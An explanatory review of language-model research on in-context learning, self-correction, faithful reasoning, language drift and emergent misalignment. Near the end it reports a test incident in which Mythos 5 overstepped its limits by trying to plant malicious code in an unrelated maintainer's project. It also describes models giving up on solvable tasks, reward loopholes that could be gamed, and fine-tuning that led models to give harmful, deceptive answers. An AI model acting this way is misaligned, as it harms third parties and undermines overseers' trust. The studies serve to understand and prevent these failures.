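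Reward training worked only if the models already switched at the right moment often enough. When the pre-training games contained the right switch in at most one of 232 decisions that called for it, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much reward training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at a frequency of one in 232. Of 210 runs at different frequencies, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. So a successful run usually learned a general habit of trying the other tool, and applied it even to rules on which it had hardly ever tried that tool.

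These models had at most 85 million parameters, and they got their evidence by acting and observing the results. A model that reads "Paris is in England" gets no such feedback. Rewards could teach it to judge statements like this only if the training prompts included both true and false ones, along with some clue to which were which.

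## Do models act on what is new in their context?

A model that relies on its context can still fail when the context contains something entirely new, such as the rules of an invented game. It has to represent the rules in its activations and act on them. In the parcel question with the depot's notice about refused parcels, a model that answers 105 instead of 111 may have failed to represent the notice, or it may have represented the notice correctly and then calculated as usual. The answer is 105 in both cases, so researchers also ask models direct questions about the context or measure their activations.

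### New laws, manuals and data

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three steps together with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks on 500 long texts. To keep models from relying on memory, experts invented material, altered real material, or used obscure and very recent sources. The table shows the four types of task and the results for GPT-5.1, which did best of the ten models tested.

| Type of task | Typical text | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
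|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | The legal system of a fictional country | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Experimental data with an unstated pattern | 199 | 18.1% |

GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. In a check without the texts, the score was below 1%, so the tasks depend on them.

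A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 could therefore have scored 23.7% without missing most of what was new.

In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery and wants to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro detected this and refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the required airspace request, the drone's number and the destination.

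GPT-5.1 ignored part of the text in 55.3% of its failures and misused the text in 61.5%, with both errors in some answers. Models with lower scores tended to ignore the text more often, but misuse was about equally common in all ten models. The stronger models therefore seem to have been better mainly at taking the text into account.

All ten models now have successors, so the 23.7% figure applies to the frontier at the start of 2026. Wizwand's list of published results, *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*, includes scores from May 2026 for much smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B solved 10.4% of the tasks, and 15.8% with a method called ContextGuard.

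### A grid that models represent but do not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tried to separate whether models represent what is new in their context from whether they act on it. They placed unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", in the cells of a grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring cells and gave models the resulting sequence of words, but not the grid.

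To find out whether the models' activations came to reflect the grid, the researchers averaged the activations for each word at a given layer. They then calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average for word i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs of words. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. Suppose three words lie in a row and their activations are single numbers. Values of 0, 1 and 2 give (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. Swapping the last two values gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.83.

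In four open models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, the activations generally matched the grid better as the sequence grew. The models could also continue the sequence reliably when it was part of their own unfinished answer. They did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to begin a new answer, although their activations reflected the grid equally well.

A second test required the models to use the grid for another task. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty in learning the rule can't fully explain the low scores. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a model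 has it but doesn't use it for the task.

One possible reason is the structure of a transformer. Attention in each layer uses what earlier positions held at the same depth, so the early layers that process the next words cannot use a grid that forms only in late layers. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the information available to earlier layers might help. A written chain of thought could do this, because the model processes its own words again from the first layer.

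GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt spelled out the grid. They could also often tell that a sequence came from a grid, though the scoring didn't check whether they placed the words in the right cells.

The evidence that the open models had a usable map is also incomplete. Neighbouring words could have similar activations simply because attention mixes each word with the one before it. The researchers measured the grid without altering it, whereas Minder and colleagues altered a model's activations and changed whether it relied on context or memory.

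### Rules that contradict training

The usual meanings of "city" and "wing" don't help on the grid, but they don't suggest a wrong answer either. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the familiar meanings of symbols do. The researchers gave 11 models short programs together with formal rules for running them. In one version they swapped the meanings of common operators, so that "+" subtracts and "<" means "greater than". The rule for "+" then becomes

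⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ − v₂

with σ standing for the current values of the program's variables. Under this rule, 2 + 2 is 0. In another version they replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

In CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning*, models predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy when the code kept its usual meaning. Changed meanings and more complex programs lowered accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out every step of a program's execution, most scored zero and the best reached 35%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on all three kinds of task, but it too failed on complex programs.

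Models could fail this way even if they followed the rules at most steps, because errors accumulate here too. The median program translated by a language model runs for 180 steps. A model that applied the rules correctly at 98% of steps, with independent errors, would get through all 180 only 3% of the time. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) therefore looks for the limit with an easier task, in which the model only has to predict whether a program finishes and, if it doesn't, which rule the program broke.

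### How irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Models can also do worse because of text they correctly recognise as irrelevant. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, both alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The extract reduced Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. The other four models also reasoned less and lost accuracy.

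Shorter reasoning isn't always harmful. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, on science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. In maths, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model's first candidate answer, when it usually checks its work. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B continue it. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. Both conditions started from the same reasoning, so the difference came from the prompt. The model also expressed more confidence in the same partial solutions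 when the irrelevant text was present.

Asking for maximum effort didn't restore the length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still wrote 51% fewer tokens with the Shakespeare extract than without it, as it had with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy with the extract rose by about three to four points in two other models but fell by two points in gpt-oss-120b.

Fine-tuning did restore the length. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT further on a tenth of its original reasoning data, after adding irrelevant text or conversation to most of the examples. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

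| Irrelevant context in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 96.1% | 2,671 | 2,869 |
| Conversation, 16,000 tokens | 92.2% | 94.5% | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| Conversation, 32,000 tokens | 89.1% | 89.8% | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4% | 93.8% | 1,908 | 2,806 |

After this training, accuracy rose in every condition, including the one with no irrelevant context. Irrelevant context had lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.4 points before the training, and it lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 points afterwards. The model had learned to keep reasoning for as long as usual, but the extra reasoning did little to reduce this loss.

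### Giving up on solvable puzzles

Models sometimes abandon a task and write that it would exceed their token limit, although they have enough tokens left. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety, but the term doesn't imply that models have feelings. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and twelve need 4,095.

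Giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Across six models, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the reasoning contained such statements, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. In those cases the models also overestimated how many tokens they had used by about 24%, but in other cases they underestimated by 19%. The models gave these estimates after answering, so the figures can't show that overestimating made them give up.

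The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct Tower of Hanoi solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements, and trained a control model on correct solutions without this filter. The shortest-path puzzles in the table require the model to find a route across a grid, and neither model's fine-tuning data included them.

| Puzzle | Before | Filtered solutions | All correct solutions |
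|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Shortest path, 7 × 7 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The training examples had even numbers of disks, so puzzles with five or seven disks were also new. On seven-disk puzzles, the measured rate of context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%.

The model's rise from 3.3% to 30.0% on small grids suggests that it learned something more general than how to move disks. Most of this transfer came from training on correct solutions, whether or not they mentioned token limits, since the control model reached 23.3%. If there were 30 puzzles of each size, as in the main Hanoi test, the filter accounts for only two of the eight additional solutions. The filter mattered much more on the five-disk Hanoi puzzles, where the control model did far worse than before training.

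### Facts that changed the answer but not the action

An incident in July 2026 shows how far a model's actions can differ from its answers about the same information. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. By design, the test allowed internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

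Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the situation in a simulation, starting from the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task. To this summary they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

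After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The model could therefore act on an explicit order in the summary, but it didn't act on facts that implied the same conclusion.

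Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking would cause harm. In the runs where models attacked, only 11% to 57% of the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants also have these files.

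The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that treated the people as simulated was right about the replay. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. But recognising the simulation doesn't easily explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since the same summary led it to answer that the harm would be real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing that would require details of how Anthropic trained it.

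### Which steps prompting and training improve

Prompts help most with the last step when they state what follows from the information, as the order not to attack did. Coordinates help at an earlier step by supplying a grid that the model would otherwise have to work out. Getting a model to think harder helps less. On CL-bench, a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing on several kinds of task.

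Training has also changed how models act. Fine-tuning made gpt-oss-20b less likely to give up on puzzles, and in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with relevant documents used supporting documents better on new questions. Neither result shows that training improved how models represent new information. To test that, researchers could repeat the grid measurements before and after training, and check whether altering the grid in the activations changes the model's answers.

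## Does correcting a model's written output correct its reasoning?

If a model answers 105 when the depot's notice makes the right answer 111, a user can ask it to check its work. The model may find the step it got wrong, or it may just write a different number. Even a correct revision shows little about the model's reasoning unless the written steps led to the answer. If they didn't, editing or rewarding those steps may not change the computation that produced the answer.

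### Early results on revision

The first reports of self-correction were encouraging, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the gains depended on knowing the right answers. Earlier researchers had used the answer key to stop a model once its answer was right, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing would have raised it to about 88%, because each question has five options and two guesses among the remaining four would correct half of the wrong answers.

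Without the answer key, one round of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

The researchers also found that some earlier studies had used a weak initial prompt. In one writing task, the revision prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When the researchers put the full explanation in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

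Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone made self-correction work in general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model got trustworthy outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data. It could also work when the model could check the parts of an answer one at a time, such as the names in a list.

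### Fixed answers and spoiled answers

Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · f − A · s

The table applies this to two hypothetical models that each answer 1,000 questions. Both correct 30% of their wrong answers and change 5% of their right answers to wrong ones.

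| First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 69.0% |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% |

The two models are equally good at revising, but revision lowers the accuracy of the more accurate one because it has more right answers to spoil. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when a model's initial accuracy A equals f / (f + s), which is about 86% here, where f is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils.

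Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this formula to 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than 87% of the first answers are correct. The model's first answers were 89.3% correct, so revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

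Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K after revising its answers, although it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score before revision was only 17.4%, which is suspiciously low for this model. Some of its first answers may have been unfinished or in a format the marking program could not read. If so, revision may have fixed the format and not the reasoning.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five requests with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. When a request pressed the models harder to change their answers, the additional changes spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

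### Tasks where a second look helps

A model is less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one if it can easily check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only means putting them into the formula. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

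Revision also helped on average in other tasks, but less consistently. Across a broad set of reasoning tasks, the gain from revision had a correlation of 0.65 with how easy the answers were to check, as rated by two language models.

Some of the gains are weak evidence that the models can correct themselves. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so it gained mainly because it had few right answers to begin with. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

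Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with first answers, so their comparison can't show whether revising works better than making a second, independent attempt. Huang and colleagues had earlier tested a similar question by having copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, this debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote among independent answers reached 88.2%.

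### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Correcting an error seems to require noticing it, finding the wrong step and repairing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately on school maths problems that three older models had answered wrongly.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Fixed when asked to check | Fixed after the model named the wrong step |
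|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude recognised far fewer of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, but fixed about as many. A model can apparently correct a solution by working through the problem again, without first judging the old solution to be wrong. But the recognition test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's high score may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong whether or not they are.

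Trying to identify the incorrect step made GPT-3.5 and Claude less successful, perhaps because they often misidentified it and then stuck with their choice. DeepSeek improved, though only from five to eight solutions out of 30.

DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models but fixed the smallest share of its errors when asked to check, five out of 30. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to repair than slips in arithmetic. That explanation is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish that DeepSeek corrects a smaller share than the other models, and the models themselves classified their errors.

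Small models can fail to correct themselves even with much more help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions together with the right answers. Each model had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then retry the question with only that hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so a retry could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a second try without a hint would probably have fixed some of these errors too.

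Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many of them repeated themselves or included unrelated statements. The researchers argue that a model that fails when given the right answer will also fail without it. That is reasonable for this procedure, but writing a useful hint is a separate skill, since a model might find its error and still be unable to describe it without giving the answer away.

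### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train models to revise their answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried supervised fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy on competition maths problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. The researchers then trained the model to write a correct solution after a wrong one. After this training, revision raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

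Training the model to imitate corrections fell short for two reasons. First, the wrong solutions it learned to correct came from the model before training, so as training went on, it got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own new mistakes. Second, it learned to change very little. When the researchers added pairs of correct solutions to teach it to leave right answers alone, it no longer fixed any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones.

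Reward training deals with the first problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes. It does not deal with the second, since a model can earn the full reward by improving its first attempt and then repeating it. The researchers' method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises any drift in the first attempt from the original model's answers. To earn more, the model has to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

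bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and two right answers get no bonus. The total reward is therefore 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but 2 for two right answers. In principle, this could train a model to get the first attempt wrong and then correct it. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened.

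After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revision was 15.6 points better than in the original model, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Its ability to fix wrong answers improved more in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed wrong answers on 15.2% of the problems in one test after training, compared with 7.9% before, although it had trained on a different set of programming problems.

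Later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, often revise within a single chain of thought, which may leave less to correct when they are separately asked to revise. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended reasoning tasks.

### Repeated moral instructions

Revision has worked better when the aim was to make an answer less toxic or biased. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, gave Zephyr-7B, an open model, the same kind of instruction in every round of revision, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. Its answers improved, then stopped changing much after one round on multiple-choice questions about social groups and after about six rounds when the task was to write less toxic text.

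To explain this, Liu and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxicity and compared its direction with the model's activations in each round. The activations moved away from toxicity and then settled. The model's uncertainty also fell, in that its possible answers became more similar in meaning. A simple classifier could predict with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty had risen or fallen between two rounds, using only the change in activations. They conclude that the instructions activate moral concepts, which make the model more certain and so stabilise its answers.

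These findings are correlational because the researchers changed the instructions but never altered the activations directly. The wording could have caused both the concepts and the certainty. An immoral instruction midway through the conversation immediately made the activations more toxic, even after several moral ones. The model therefore seems to respond to the latest instruction, without any lasting change in its standards.

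The instruction also specifies what the user wants, whereas a request to check a sum adds no information about the sum. In the multiple-choice test, the first round already included the instruction, so the model reached its best score before revising anything, and the gain came from a better prompt. Stable answers aren't necessarily right either, and the researchers left reasoning tasks out of their analysis.

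### Whether the written reasoning leads to the answer

A model can write correct steps without using them. Its answer, 105, may already be fixed before it writes "3 × 40 = 120", in which case editing that line would not change the answer. Rewards for correct answers do not prevent this, because they depend only on the final answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures to test for it. The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after k tokens, make it answer at once and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens of reasoning in total,

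CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the model gives the answer 105 a probability of 0.9 however early it has to answer, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second, the divergence is 0.37 for the first half of the tokens and 0 for the second, so CIR is about 0.18.

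The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, "multiply 3 by 40 and subtract 15" would score 1, while "work out how many parcels the vans delivered" would score 0. SR does not check whether the reasoning is correct.

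Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. When it learned to rotate and crop grids of numbers, for example, its accuracy rose while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In geometry, however, it learned to write out intermediate results and use them.

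They then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. It scored about five points higher than the model that reasoned on the puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but 18 points lower on the others. The written reasoning was therefore useful on some tasks and mostly unnecessary on others, even though the rewards were of the same kind.

Fine-tuning the model on good reasoning before reward training helped. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers used 64 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini and did not train the model on the final answers. After reward training, CIR reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, SR reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%.

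Another remedy, which needs no examples from a stronger model, is to add either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. When Yu and colleagues did this, raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could exploit the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers removed such repetitions before measuring it.

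The CIR reward may also have a loophole. A model that knows the answer at once can raise its score by giving that answer a low probability until the reasoning ends. The researchers found more concrete intermediate steps after this training, which suggests that the model did not do this, but CIR alone can't rule it out.

### Training for faithful reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They cannot observe this directly, so they use several indirect measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to do well on one measure also improves its scores on the others.

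Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or paraphrasing it. If the reasoning is faithful, the first three changes should alter the answer, and paraphrasing should leave it the same. Researchers also alter the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step, then check whether its answer changes.

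For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model to reproduce the best chain, or to prefer it to the worst. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Training models on the measure that alters the weights improved their text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases. Training them on one of the text-based measures improved the weight-based score in 40 of 48 cases, but improved the other text-based scores in only 96 of 144. If nothing had carried over, scores would still have risen by chance in about half of the cases. A model can learn to react to any change in its reasoning, even one that doesn't matter. Training models to react to inserted mistakes made them worse at ignoring paraphrases in eight of 12 cases.

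In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model was given the fact that rest is good for health and had to choose the best way to improve health. It correctly chose a spa trip, but wrote that the benefit was often cosmetic and might not improve health in general. After training, it chose the same answer and gave the fact about rest as its reason. Training should make the written reasoning support the answer in this way, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the fact about rest had determined the answer all along.

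The improvements were small, averaging 0.013 to 0.020 on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy rose by six to eight points on one set of questions and hardly changed on the other. The results are good evidence that the measures capture different properties, so a higher score on one doesn't establish that a model's reasoning has become more faithful.

### When the language of the reasoning drifts

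Reasoning can also be hard for people to follow even when it determines the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that this happens when reward training teaches a model something new. They define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(H ‖ π), where H is the distribution of replies people would write to a prompt and π is the distribution of the model's replies.

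Supervised fine-tuning provably keeps drift below a fixed limit, because it trains the model towards a fixed body of text. Rewarding only the answer sets no such limit, because the words between the question and the answer don't affect the reward. The proof establishes how much drift the reward permits, but not how much training usually produces. It also leaves out the penalty many developers add for drifting from the original model.

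Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This doesn't establish their conclusion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance, because their definition of drift includes the model's answers. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time and a model gets it wrong once in a million. That difference alone adds about 1.1 to the drift, even if the model's reasoning is in perfect English. As the model's error rate approaches zero, the drift grows without limit. They acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but still count it as language drift.

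Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, both with rewards and by supervised fine-tuning, and ran each kind of training five times. They gave three other models parts of the resulting reasoning, without the question, and tested how well those models predicted the answer it was leading to. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the other models' predictions were less accurate after reward training than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy on the task. In one example, a reward-trained Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

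Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost no such difference. It could already solve many of the problems before training, while Llama and Gemma solved less than a tenth. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after giving its answer instead of inventing another question. These results fit the idea that drift accompanies new behaviour, but the three models also differ in other ways, and the researchers used only one set of problems.

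The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble following the reasoning of copies from other reward-training runs than the fine-tuned models had with copies from other fine-tuning runs. The reward-trained models apparently learned a different way of writing in each run, so a developer can't count on one model to follow another's reasoning just because both had the same training.

Deleting the strange passages isn't a safe remedy, because models can use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier finding by Jose (2025) that removing illegible passages from reasoning models' chains of thought considerably lowered their performance.

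## When training on narrow outputs changes behaviour in unrelated situations

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the training examples. The clearest cases involve dispositions, such as a readiness to deceive, rather than skills such as arithmetic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

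### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Every answer had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the program should fetch pages only from a company's own website. The code checks each address against a pattern in which a dot stands for any character, so it would accept evil-mycompany.com as well as alerts.mycompany.com.

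Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and counted the misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers. The rate was 20% on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the effect appears, and it is still notable for a model whose training examples contained only code.

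### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control set with the same insecure answers, but in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

The two sets of insecure code contained identical answers, so the difference in later behaviour must have come from the requests. Giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, but giving it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. The model therefore learned from both the answers and what the context implied about them.

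The control did not remove the effect in every model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the class version and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they added a sentence about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. With the same sentence, the rate stayed near zero in GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code. It was only 0.3% in GPT-4o trained on the class version, so the control still works well in the model originally tested.

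Context had a stronger effect when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to write them inside a Python template.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations. They then compared each feature's activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice and insecure code, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.

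The researchers then steered the model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. Ten features had the strongest effect. Adding them made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The most effective one, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by having it play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

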